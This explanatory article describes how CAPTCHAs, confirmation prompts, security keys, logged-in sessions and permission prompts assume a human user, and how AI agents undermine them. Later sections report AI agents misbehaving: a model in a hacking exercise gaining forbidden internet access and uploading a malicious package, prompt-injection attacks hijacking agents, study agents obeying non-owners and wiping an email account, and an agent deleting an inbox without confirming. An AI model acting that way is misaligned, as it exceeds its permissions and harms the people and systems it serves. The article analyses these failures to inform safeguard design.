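# Hidden assumptions of human presence in legal, financial and software systems

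## What does it mean for a system to assume that a human is present?

Websites, banks, stock exchanges and courts depend on rules and technical safeguards designed with people in mind. Many of these work only if a human being reads the notice, presses the button, fills in the form and takes responsibility for the result. For a long time nobody had to state that condition, because only people could do these things. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, observes that legal systems developed over thousands of years to guide human beings, and later companies and other artificial persons. It says it is not yet clear whether these systems will suit AI equally well. AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using software, websites or accounts, now perform many acts that once needed a person.

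When someone buys a concert ticket online, the seller and the buyer's bank assume at several steps that a person is present. The buyer looks at a seating plan drawn for human eyes. When she logs in, the seller treats her account as one customer and uses it to enforce a limit on tickets per buyer. She then solves a CAPTCHA, an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, and the seller expects each attempt to take someone a moment's effort. When she ticks a box beside the terms of sale, the seller records an agreement by a person who could have read them. Her bank sends a payment request to her phone, expecting her to check the amount before approving it. If the card turns out to be stolen, the seller and the police expect to find a person behind the purchase.

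Before a person presses the final button on a web page, she has read or skimmed the page, decided what she wants and accepted the consequences. The website receives only the click, as TinyFish's *What a Click Carries*, an essay in a software vendor's newsletter, points out. A program that presses the same button sends an identical request.

A rule or safeguard makes an *assumption of human presence* when it works only if a person performs the act, whether or not the rule mentions this condition. Some of these assumptions are explicit. The United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a "natural person", the legal term for a human being as opposed to a company, so a program does not qualify. Other assumptions are hidden. An office may receive a manageable number of complaints because its complaints form is tedious to fill in, although neither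 the form nor the rules behind it mention tedium, and the person who drew up the form may never have thought about it. Much of the web seems to have acquired its assumptions without planning. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) traces the exclusion of non-human visitors to three decades of design choices that were each reasonable in isolation, and finds no single decision to exclude them.

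### Agents, bots and principals

A *bot* is any program that acts automatically online. It can be as simple as a script of a few lines that fetches a page, fills in two fields, submits them and starts again. Such a script follows steps its author wrote in advance, so it will probably stop working if the seller redesigns the page.

An AI agent chooses its steps as it goes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines agents built on language models as systems that repeatedly plan how to make progress, act with the tools they have, and observe what happened. Surrounding software turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. Such a system can work out which button leads to the checkout on a page designed for people, and try something else if the seats have gone. The Law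 Commission gives the example of a person who tells an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent splits the goal into parts, books flights and rooms through a web browser, and downloads the boarding passes. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a policy brief from the university's institute for human-centred AI, adds that agents can make such purchases with payment details the user has stored.

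In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) built a test that distinguishes agents from scripts. Their software fills a story template with randomly chosen names and facts, then poses a question that the visitor can answer only by understanding the passage. Eight language models reached 96.5% accuracy on these challenges, using an average of 1,647 tokens, the fragments of text by which providers meter model use. The test works only if simple scripts do worse and the service keeps its templates private. Xu and Li designed it for services that welcome agents but want to keep scripts out, which suggests a shift away from assuming that visitors are human.

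The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The term comes from the law of agency, which governs estate agents, brokers and others who act for someone else, and its legal and technical meanings only partly overlap. Lawyers and computer scientists both know that instructions are incomplete, and both have ways of holding an agent to what the principal wants. But *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer science has paid too little attention to two central concerns of agency law, the agent's loyalty and the third parties who deal with the agent. The ticket seller is one of those third parties. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, argue that checking a user or a device is no longer enough for someone in that position, who also needs to know which agent is acting, for whom, and with what permission.

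### Four things a person brings

Bandara and colleagues list four assumptions that have always been built into websites: the visitor is a single individual, moves at human speed, reads for personal use, and is accountable for their actions. This list suits publishing, but for safeguards in general, attention matters more than personal use. The four human contributions are therefore individuality, human speed, attention, and accountability.

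A person is *one distinct individual*. Someone can open a second account under another name, but posing as fifty customers takes work. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the ways societies identify people and recognise them in law are easy to overlook, and that AI agents have no equivalent system of identity and registration. One person may run many agents, and several agents may share one account.

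A person is also *attentive*, at least some of the time. A prompt such as "Send £900 to this account?" protects its reader only by giving them a chance to notice that something is wrong. People skim and click through, so designers may have relied on more attention than users gave. An agent may process every word of the terms of sale, which most buyers don't, while the principal still knows nothing about them.

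A system may also assume that its user has *limited speed and effort*. Xu and Li note that everything a human does online takes time and attention, whereas a script can repeat a request at almost no cost. Agents fall between the two, since someone pays for the computing each step uses. A principal who would have given up out of boredom after the third form may happily pay for an agent to fill in three hundred.

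Last, a person is *exposed to punishment*. She can lose money, a licence or her liberty, and fear of that may deter her from breaking a rule. A program has none of these to lose. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, calls AI agents "de facto" subjects of law because their actions either comply with rules or break them, even though the agents have no legal personality. Any penalty must fall on the principal, the developer or the deployer, so somebody has to identify them first.

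Most safeguards draw on more than one of these contributions. The table marks the main ones for each.

| Mechanism | Distinct individual | Attention | Limited speed and effort | Exposure to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHAs | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Confirmation prompts | | ✓ | | |
| Rate limits (caps on requests in a given time) and per-person caps | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Clickwrap (terms accepted by a tick or a button) | | ✓ | | ✓ |
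| Signatures | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Payment rules | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Trading safeguards | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Liability based on fault | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Procedures limited by effort | | | ✓ | |

Systems that assume a person is paying attention often also assume that the person can be punished. For example, a rule that holds people to what they sign gives them a reason to read it first, but that reason is much weaker when the signer has nothing to lose.

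### How the assumption fails

A *wrong admission* happens when a safeguard meant for people lets a program through. For example, a password login page establishes that the visitor controls an account, but Xu and Li point out that a program with valid credentials passes just as a person would.

In a *wrong refusal*, the safeguard blocks a person or a program that a person has legitimately sent. For example, a traveller might send an agent to check whether her train refund has arrived, but the rail company's site blocks all automated traffic. Bandara and colleagues object to blanket blocking for this reason. They want an agent acting for someone to have the same access that person would have, subject to rate limits and a requirement that the agent identify itself.

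A *wrong attribution* occurs when a system records a program's act as something a person knowingly did. For example, an agent ticks "I have read and accept the terms", and the seller's log shows that the customer accepted them at 14:02.

Stricter checks on a website usually reduce wrong admissions but increase wrong refusals, and looser checks do the opposite. Wrong attribution differs because it can occur even when everyone gets what they wanted. For example, when a customer asks an agent to buy something and the seller wants the sale, both are satisfied, but the record of who made the purchase is still false. Nobody has much reason to examine that record until a dispute arises.

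### Difficulty as a form of regulation

The idea that difficulty can restrain people much as law does is older than AI agents. It figured in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, which the US Supreme Court decided on 22 March 1989, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989). A CBS news correspondent and the Reporters Committee had used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the FBI for the "rap sheet" (criminal history) of Charles Medico. A state crime commission had described his family's company as dominated by organised crime figures. Arrests and convictions are public events that court records usually document, and the Court of Appeals had thought any privacy interest in them was minimal at best.

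The Supreme Court disagreed. In the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, Justice Stevens took up the Government's phrase "practical obscurity". He saw "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and a computerised summary held in one place. The FBI kept such summaries on more than 24 million people. Stevens thought the public money spent compiling them was evidence that the information was not otherwise freely available. The Court held that releasing a private citizen's rap sheet to a third party would always be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. Justices Blackmun and Brennan accepted the result but rejected the blanket rule, which they thought might hide, for example, a congressional candidate's recent conviction for tax fraud.

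Computers had removed the labour that kept these histories obscure, and the Court replaced it with a legal bar. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) gives a general account of such situations. It starts from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's list of four things that regulate behaviour: law, markets, social norms, and the physical and technical state of the world, which Surden calls structure. All four work by making conduct more burdensome. Structural constraints can be explicit, like a fence built to keep others out, or *latent*, by-products of what technology happens to make difficult. Surden's example is sensitive personal information in paper court files. Anyone could look for it, but hardly anyone did, because it meant visiting the records office, asking a clerk for the boxes and reading thousands of pages. Searchable files on public websites removed the need for that work.

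Latent constraints are strong while they last. A law only deters, and on the economic account that Surden borrows, people will break it when they expect to gain more than the expected sanction:

expected sanction = probability of detection × probability of conviction × penalty

A structural constraint can prevent the conduct outright without anyone enforcing it. But it can disappear suddenly when a new technology makes the conduct easier. Surden compares the effect to the repeal of a privacy law, except that no legislature has decided anything. He advises policymakers to look for such protections before the technology spreads and to ask whether each deserves an explicit rule. That rule can also be narrower than the constraint it replaces, because the constraint stopped harmless conduct as well as harmful conduct.

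Surden was writing about privacy, but his account fits the tedious complaints form too. It also suggests why AI agents could weaken legal constraints as well as structural ones. If nobody can trace an act to a principal, the chance of conviction falls, and so does the expected sanction. The account explains less about safeguards that rely on attention. A confirmation prompt takes almost no effort to answer, and it fails when nobody notices the mistake, however much effort the click takes.

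### How large are the gaps?

Some lawyers think much of this is less new than it looks, because courts have long dealt with actors that are not human. *Operational Agency* (2026) traces legal fictions from Roman slaves, people who acted without legal personhood, to the modern corporation, which the US Supreme Court described in 1819 as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible". By 1909 the same court had accepted that a corporation could commit a crime. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares AI systems to dogs, which the law treats as objects even though they can injure people. When an AI system causes harm, the people and companies behind it, such as its owner, maker or user, can be liable without the system being a legal person.

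*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), published by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce in July 2026, is the fullest recent statement of this view. It covers unintended harms. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce concluded that English law can generally deal with these harms without a new regime for AI. An AI system has no legal personality, so responsibility must fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy or use it. A developer or deployer would very probably be liable for what a system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

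Others are less confident. Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that rules on authority, negligence, consent and record-keeping assume an organisation can point to a person who decided. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) quotes the Law Commission's warning of "liability gaps", harms for which "no natural or legal person is liable". According to Freshfields, the taskforce itself accepts that when nobody is at fault, the loss will mostly stay with whoever suffered it.

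The comparison with corporations holds only in part. A company has a registered identity and assets that a court can seize, so it can stand in for a person on two of the four counts. It mostly relied on its staff for the other two. When a company bought tickets, an employee usually read the page and pressed the button at human speed. An agent can do that job without the employee. The taskforce's argument is also about legal rules, which judges can apply to facts that nobody foresaw. No judge interprets a rate limit or a CAPTCHA, and an office that relied on a tedious form to limit complaints has no rule to reinterpret when they multiply.

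## Can a website still tell a person from a program?

For more than twenty years, the CAPTCHA has been the usual way for websites to admit people and keep programs out. *CAPTCHA* (2003), by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, sets out the theory behind it and gives an online poll as one example of why websites needed it. In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot asked readers to name the best graduate school in computer science, and recorded their internet addresses to prevent repeat voting. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000.

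### A test that depends on the state of AI

Von Ahn and colleagues modelled the CAPTCHA on encryption. Some encryption is secure only as long as nobody can factor very large numbers in a reasonable time, and a CAPTCHA is secure only as long as nobody has solved a particular AI problem, such as reading distorted words. Under their definition, at least a share α of people must pass with a probability above β, and any program that passes with a probability above η must provide a way to solve a problem that AI researchers agree is hard. How the test works can be public, except for the random choices behind each puzzle. They called this a "win-win situation" because either the test holds and websites can tell people from programs, or someone breaks it and AI has advanced.

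The protection comes from the gap between β and η. A website can widen a small gap by repeating the test, since a program that passes one time in ten will pass twice in a row only one time in a hundred. If programs do as well as people, repetition shuts out both equally. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that many AI researchers expected every hard problem to be solved eventually. They proposed switching to a new puzzle whenever a program could solve the old one, which works until designers run out of tasks that are easy for people but hard for programs.

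*Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) traces how CAPTCHA puzzles changed. Google, which owns the widely used reCAPTCHA service, began replacing distorted text with photographs from Street View in 2012, and by 2014 programs could read the text with over 99% accuracy. That year Google introduced reCAPTCHA v2, which asks visitors to tick a box, analyses their behaviour, and shows an image puzzle to those who fail this check. By 2016 researchers had beaten both the behaviour check and the image puzzles with high accuracy. Some newer CAPTCHAs require no action from visitors. They collect information about the visitor's behaviour and browser in the background and use it to estimate whether the visitor is a program.

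Background scoring assumes that a person's visit will resemble those of ordinary people, whereas a puzzle tests whether the visitor can do something that programs can't. Someone with unusual habits or an unusual browser may therefore look like a program. AI agents, on the other hand, can look like people. They operate real browsers and handle web pages in more human-like ways than older scripts, according to Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*.

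### Paid solvers

Even a puzzle that no program could solve would not have proved that the visitor was human. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied an industry that paid people to solve CAPTCHAs for other people's programs. Prices had fallen from about $10 per thousand solutions in 2006 to as little as $1. A person solved each puzzle, as the test's designers intended, but the website then admitted a program.

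Motoyama and colleagues treated the CAPTCHA as a cost that deters anyone for whom, say, an email account is worth less than getting past the puzzle. At the time, software was rarely cheaper than human labour. They calculated that a $10,000 program with 30% accuracy would need more than 65 million attempts before it became cheaper than human labour at 50 cents per thousand CAPTCHAs, and websites usually changed their puzzles long before then. The owner of one solving service, who had tried software, told them it was "a big waste of time."

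General-purpose AI models may change that calculation, since nobody has to write a new program for each new puzzle. Many puzzle-solving services now combine AI with paid workers, according to an annual bot study from April 2026 quoted in *Problems: Proof of Personhood*.

### People against programs, 2023 to 2025

Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs and compared the results with the best attacks in earlier research. On distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and scored between 50% and 84%, while programs took under a second and scored 99.8%. On reCAPTCHA's image puzzles, people took 15 to 26 seconds and scored 81%, while programs took 17.5 seconds and scored 85%. The accuracy gap was wider on hCaptcha, a rival image service, where people scored 71% to 81% and programs scored 98%.

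The figures for programs came from separate papers, so people and programs were not compared on the same puzzles. The human scores for text puzzles also depend partly on how answers were marked. The researchers had no answer key, so they counted how often people agreed with one another, and agreement rose to between 73% and 93% once they ignored capital letters. Still, programs had matched or overtaken people on these familiar puzzles, and a CAPTCHA depends on people doing better.

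On newer puzzles, AI agents did much worse than people. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 225 puzzles of 20 interactive types, such as counting objects or dragging pieces into place. It leaves out distorted text and simple image recognition because basic programs could already solve them. People solved 93.3%. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40%, which corresponds to eight puzzles out of twenty because each agent was tested on each type once. The paper lists a cost of $66.40 for o3, far more than the dollar per thousand that human solvers had charged.

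With a gap that large, repeating the test would still have worked. If each attempt is independent, a website that required three correct answers in a row would have admitted only about 6% of agents, but it would also have turned away about 19% of people.

Later in 2025, Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* reported a test of three models on reCAPTCHA v2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of its trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. An agent could try several puzzles in each trial, and the success rate on individual puzzles was lower. All three models solved fewer than 2% of the puzzles in which one object spreads over several squares. There were only 75 trials in total, and the top two models differed by a single trial. Roundtable sells a competing way of checking that visitors are human.

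GPT-5 did badly largely because it kept revising its answers until the puzzles expired. The time limit stopped a program that was slower than a person, although designers of safeguards usually worry that programs are too fast.

### Puzzle-solving in 2026

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle, using purpose-built web pages. It varied the conditions to find where agents failed. Some pages had irrelevant or misleading material around the puzzle, and some had harder versions of the puzzles. In another condition, a correct answer counted only if the record of the agent's actions was consistent with having worked through the puzzle. The table gives average success rates for the three models that did best on clean pages.

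| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean page (ten types) | 90.0% | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| Cluttered page (ten types) | 79.2% | 65.8% | 70.4% |
| Harder puzzles (five types) | 62.0% | 24.0% | 37.0% |
| Solving process also checked (eight types) | 23.8% | 45.0% | 26.3% |

The leading models had almost no trouble with distorted text, but even Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 55.5% when clicking icons in a given order. It did worst when the test also checked the solving process. On eight types of challenge, it scored 88% when only the answer counted but 23.8% when the process counted too. Agents could often find the right answer, but not by the process expected of a person. Song and colleagues concluded that agents could not yet reliably stand in for people on protected websites.

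Newer models have since produced conflicting evidence. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported in *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 had cleared all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a web game that parodies CAPTCHAs with increasingly absurd tasks, such as drawing a perfect circle and parking a car. The result shows that the model can complete these tasks, but not how often it would succeed on a real website.

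The same month, Anthropic published the transcript of a hacking exercise in which its Mythos 5 model had gained internet access it was not supposed to have. The model tried to register an account with a public index of software and encountered a CAPTCHA. Hundreds of the transcript's 1,022 pages concern the CAPTCHA, according to *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (Сизов, 2026). *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of the model going over the same few images, looking for the odd shape out, until the challenge expired. The model eventually uploaded a malicious package to a public database, so the CAPTCHA seems only to have delayed it.

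Models show similar failures outside CAPTCHAs. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, in seven categories ranging from reading text to visual tracking, and found consistent weaknesses.

Designers can therefore probably still find puzzles that favour people. But websites have to allow some mistakes because people make them, and a second attempt also helps a model that is usually right.

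### Solving a puzzle and escaping detection

Roundtable compared five products that check visitors in the background, including reCAPTCHA v3, hCaptcha, Cloudflare Turnstile and its own Proof of Human, and found significant differences in how well they detected bots and AI agents. The company has a commercial interest in how its rivals perform. Roundtable also reports in *Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* that reCAPTCHA v3 fails to detect agents using real browsers, and gives a test of OpenAI's Operator agent as an example.

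A detection rate means little unless we know how often the same product mistakes people for agents, because a product that flagged every visitor would catch every agent.

Roundtable's finding that reCAPTCHA v3 missed agents is compatible with Song and colleagues' finding that agents are brittle, because the two tests measured different things. Song and colleagues measured whether an agent could complete a puzzle, and they state that their pages do not reproduce the full bot detection of real services. Roundtable measured whether a product detected the agent behind the visit. An agent that is very bad at puzzles can still enter a website that never shows it one, while another may solve the puzzle and lose access because its behaviour looks automated. The background check is often enough to decide access. In the 2023 study by Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, between 71% and 85% of participants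 got through reCAPTCHA without seeing an image puzzle.

The choice of product therefore matters a lot, and most websites that use one have chosen Google's reCAPTCHA. *The State of Web Vitals* (2026) found it on 26% of 210,902 sites, compared with 0.5% for hCaptcha and 0.2% for Turnstile. The reCAPTCHA figure covers all versions, so it may include sites that still use older ones.

Many websites have little protection against bots. DataDome (2026), which sells bot protection, sent ten types of bot to more than 20,000 popular sites. Of these sites, 65.3% stopped none of the bots and 2.4% stopped all ten. The share that stopped every bot was 8.4% in 2024, but the decline may partly reflect the more advanced bots in the latest test. DataDome calls the 65.3% "completely unprotected", which overstates the result, because a site may deliberately let programs read its public pages and still guard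 its checkout.

Nobody has a reliable count of how many visitors are programs. Thales (2026), another security vendor, put automated traffic at 53% of all web traffic in 2025. DataDome's figure for its own customers was about 26.5% in the year to June 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test*). The companies observe different websites, which may explain some of the difference. Detection systems count only traffic that declares itself automated or matches a known pattern (Fortune, 2026), so both totals probably leave out the agents that browse most like people.

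Even a website that could always tell programs from people would have difficulty deciding which programs to admit. Monthly AI traffic to login pages rose more than eightfold in the first half of 2026, Pogorelec reports, as people began asking assistants to check orders and retrieve account details. An assistant that a customer has authorised can at first look much like a bot trying a stolen password. Some sites deliberately refuse both, which raises legal questions.

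hCaptcha (2026) defends CAPTCHAs on more modest grounds. It argues that they slow attacks down and make them more expensive, which reduces their number. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument follows the economic view that Motoyama and colleagues took in 2010. On that view a CAPTCHA can be useful even when it cannot tell a person from a program, provided that the cost of passing it exceeds what an attacker stands to gain. Cheaper and more capable models would weaken that defence too.

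### What the checks cost people

CAPTCHAs also take up legitimate visitors' time. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik estimate that people have spent 819 million hours on at least 512 billion reCAPTCHA v2 sessions, or about six seconds per session. They value this unpaid labour at $6.1 billion or more. The total is rough because it assumes that daily use has stayed at the 100 million people reported in 2010.

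For their own study, the researchers timed more than 3,600 people, without their knowledge, as they created accounts or recovered passwords at a Californian university over 13 months. In a follow-up survey, 40% of respondents called the image puzzles annoying, while fewer than 10% said the same of the checkbox. Most participants were students, who probably cope better with CAPTCHAs than the general public. The researchers concluded that reCAPTCHA v2 offers "no security" and that websites should abandon it. "No security" seems too strong, because the best general-purpose agent in Roundtable's later test failed four in ten trials.

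Some people give up on CAPTCHAs. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues studied abandonment separately, and 174 of the 574 people who started that study left before the end, although they were being paid. Those who thought they were testing account creation were 120% more likely to leave than those who had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs. They also had more forms to fill in, which may explain part of the difference. These rates therefore don't transfer directly to a shop's checkout, where each departure could be a lost sale.

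The burden is heavier for some visitors than for others. In the same research, solving time rose by an average of 0.09 seconds for each year of age, or about four and a half seconds between a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old. *How Good Are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* (Bursztein et al., 2010) found that non-native English speakers were slower and less accurate on puzzles based on English. Audio versions, which a blind visitor may need, took 28.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 for distorted text.

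Von Ahn and colleagues foresaw part of this problem in 2003, when they noted that colour-blind people might fail a test that required distinguishing colours. A puzzle that relies on an ability most people share will wrongly reject people who lack it, and making the puzzle harder for AI can make it harder for them too.

Background scoring saves people this effort by collecting information about them. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik cite earlier research showing that Google's risk analysis drew on cookies, browsing history and details of the visitor's browser. Visitors who see no puzzle may not realise they were checked, and have little chance to object. Cloudflare is developing a protocol with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify to handle bot traffic without CAPTCHAs, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026). Other proposals would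 let visitors present a credential showing that they are people.

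## What does a confirmation prompt or a tap on a security key prove?

Before a website acts on an important request from a logged-in user, it often asks for a small gesture, such as a click on "Yes, delete my account", a six-digit code or a touch on a security key. The site treats the gesture as evidence that a person made a decision at that moment, not as a test of ability like a CAPTCHA.

An "are you sure?" box gives someone who pressed the wrong button a chance to cancel, and it gives the site a second click. Alan Buxey pointed out in *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), a discussion at the web standards body W3C, that an agent can make both clicks. An agent that misunderstood its task will probably misunderstand the box in the same way, so the second click adds little. This doesn't settle whether the click is legally binding.

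### The browser's click rule

Browsers refuse certain actions unless the visitor has just clicked or pressed a key, a rule called user activation. Without it, some scripts would open advertising windows as soon as a page loaded. WebKit's *The User Activation API*, from the project behind Apple's Safari browser, lists opening a window, sharing content and showing a payment request as examples of restricted actions. A click counts for only a short time, which is five seconds in Chrome according to text/plain's *Browser Basics User Gestures* (2020), a blog post since updated. Some actions use up the click, so the page needs another one before it can do more. According to MDN's *Sticky activation*, moving the mouse doesn't count because people may do it without intending to interact with the page.

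The click may be unrelated to the action it permits. For example, clicking to dismiss a banner may also allow the page to open a window. text/plain calls the rule one of the weakest protections against abusive sites, and notes that it sometimes allows unwanted actions and blocks wanted ones.

In *Making user activation consistent across APIs*, Ahmed and Medley write that an active page "typically implies" that the user is interacting with it or has done so since it loaded. The user activation rule can still separate the visitor's input from the page's own scripts. But an agent's input comes from the visitor's side, so its simulated clicks can probably satisfy the rule with nobody at the keyboard.

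### Codes and security keys

To sign in with a one-time code, the visitor types in a short number that the site sends to their phone or email, or that an app on their phone generates. A correct code shows that whoever is signing in could read that phone or inbox, or got the code from someone who could. It doesn't show who typed it or what they thought it was for, which is why fraudsters can use codes that they persuade people to read out over the phone.

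Sending a code to confirm that a person is present also relies on a person reading the message. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage its user's inbox and connect to chat apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. A code sent somewhere the agent can read doesn't show that a person took part.

Security keys and passkeys use WebAuthn, a standard set out in W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026). When someone registers with a site, a device called an authenticator creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key and gives the site the public one. At each sign-in the site sends a random challenge, and the authenticator signs a response that includes the site's address. If a fake site passed that response on, the real site would reject it because the address would be wrong.

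The authenticator performs one of two checks before it signs. A test of *user presence* detects only whether someone touched the device, so a colleague can pass it as easily as the owner. *User verification* requires something like a PIN or a fingerprint, to distinguish one user from another. It shows the site that the same user completed each verified sign-in with that credential, but not who that user is. W3C warns that "the same user" may be several people who know the same PIN or have all enrolled their fingerprints.

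Neither a confirmation prompt nor a tap on a security key shows that anybody understood what they were approving. The standard's definition of user consent includes reading and understanding the prompt, and a gesture is "often employed to indicate" that consent. A touch sensor can't detect whether someone read the prompt, so the site has to infer that they did, much as it does with an "are you sure?" box.

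Still, the presence test works well against agents when the authenticator is separate hardware, such as a USB key, because a program can't touch it. The standard also allows authenticators built entirely in software, which give weaker assurance. And a person may touch the key just because the agent's task has stalled, without checking what the touch will authorise. Banks use similar checks for payments, under their own rules.

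### The logged-in session

People usually make these gestures once, when they sign in. The server then sets a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser includes in every later request, and treats any request with that cookie as coming from the account holder. If an order is placed at 11:30, a fingerprint scanned at 9:00 may be the only evidence that the account holder placed it.

This shortcut was reasonable when the person who signed in was normally the one who kept clicking. An agent working in the same browser can read and order whatever that person can, so the system normally misattributes the agent's actions to her.

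One participant in the W3C discussion said that some automated browsers ask people to put their master password in a configuration file, which gives the agent more than a logged-in session. Another proposed that the user confirm at the start of a task which accounts the agent may read or act in, and that the browser stay logged out of all other accounts.

### Prompt injection

Sites also assume that what happens in a session reflects the account holder's wishes. *Prompt injection*, in which an agent takes text in a web page, email or file as an instruction, breaks that assumption. A language model receives its user's request and the material it is reading as the same kind of text, and can't always distinguish the two. If a stranger's email contains "forward your invoices to this address", a person will probably be suspicious, but an agent may forward them. The mail service has no reason to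 refuse, because the request comes from the customer's authenticated session.

Security engineers call a program in this position a "confused deputy" because it uses one person's authority to serve another. Krebs on Security reports a case from January 2026 that began with an instruction hidden in the title of a bug report. The attack reached Cline, an AI coding assistant, and put an agent on thousands of computers whose owners had not agreed to install it.

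Attacks of this kind succeed much more often against some systems than others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests of coding agents that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with an automated reviewer. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with its own automated reviewer and 19.03% without it. The evaluators used their own browser connection and left out safeguards built into the companies' browser extensions, so the rates may not match those of the finished products.

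Participants at the W3C session raised a problem that stricter limits wouldn't solve. A user sets a maximum price, and a shop uses text on its page to push the agent towards a slightly more expensive product within that limit. Advertising does this to people too, but people differ in what persuades them, whereas many copies of one agent may all respond to the same pitch.

### Confirmation from the wrong person

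Asking before it acts can restore the missing decision only if the agent asks someone with the authority to decide. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own email accounts, a chat server and extensive control of their own virtual machines. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

In one of the eleven case studies, a researcher gave a fictional password to an agent called Ash, which she did not own, and asked it to keep the password secret. She later asked Ash to delete the email that mentioned the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email and eventually offered to reset its whole email account. It asked her twice to confirm, and she approved both times, although she had no right to authorize the reset. Ash then reset the account and lost access to its mail.

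Other agents in the study obeyed people who were not their owners, and some disclosed sensitive information. Shapira and colleagues had not followed OpenClaw's security recommendations, which advise against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. They wanted to show that such failures happen, and their cases don't show how often.

An agent may also fail to ask at all. Krebs on Security reports that Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting her inbox in bulk anyway, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) explains that an instruction makes an unwanted action less likely but can't prevent it. By contrast, an agent without permission to send email can't send any. Confirmation is a dependable safeguard only when software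 outside the model enforces it.

### Approval fatigue

Most of the evidence on enforced prompts comes from coding agents, which run commands on a developer's computer and often ask permission first. Anthropic reports that users of its Claude Code agent approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The company's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

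The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, although people who click through quickly may also be more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt. The testers worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and Anthropic published the results to promote the feature that replaces the prompts. Developers protecting their own files might catch more dangerous commands, but they would have to catch far more for the prompts to be a reliable safeguard.

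Fatigue with permission prompts is older than AI agents. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review that covers five commercial agents, cites earlier research in which people tired of privacy decisions became more likely to ignore warnings or grant too much access. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) suggests, based on similar work, that adding prompts may make each one less effective. Agents make the problem worse because a single session can produce hundreds of requests.

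Many users turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. New users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and Resilient Cyber puts the share at more than 40% by 750 sessions. Growing trust could explain the rise, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. A product that learned its user's preferences from past approvals could therefore get them wrong.

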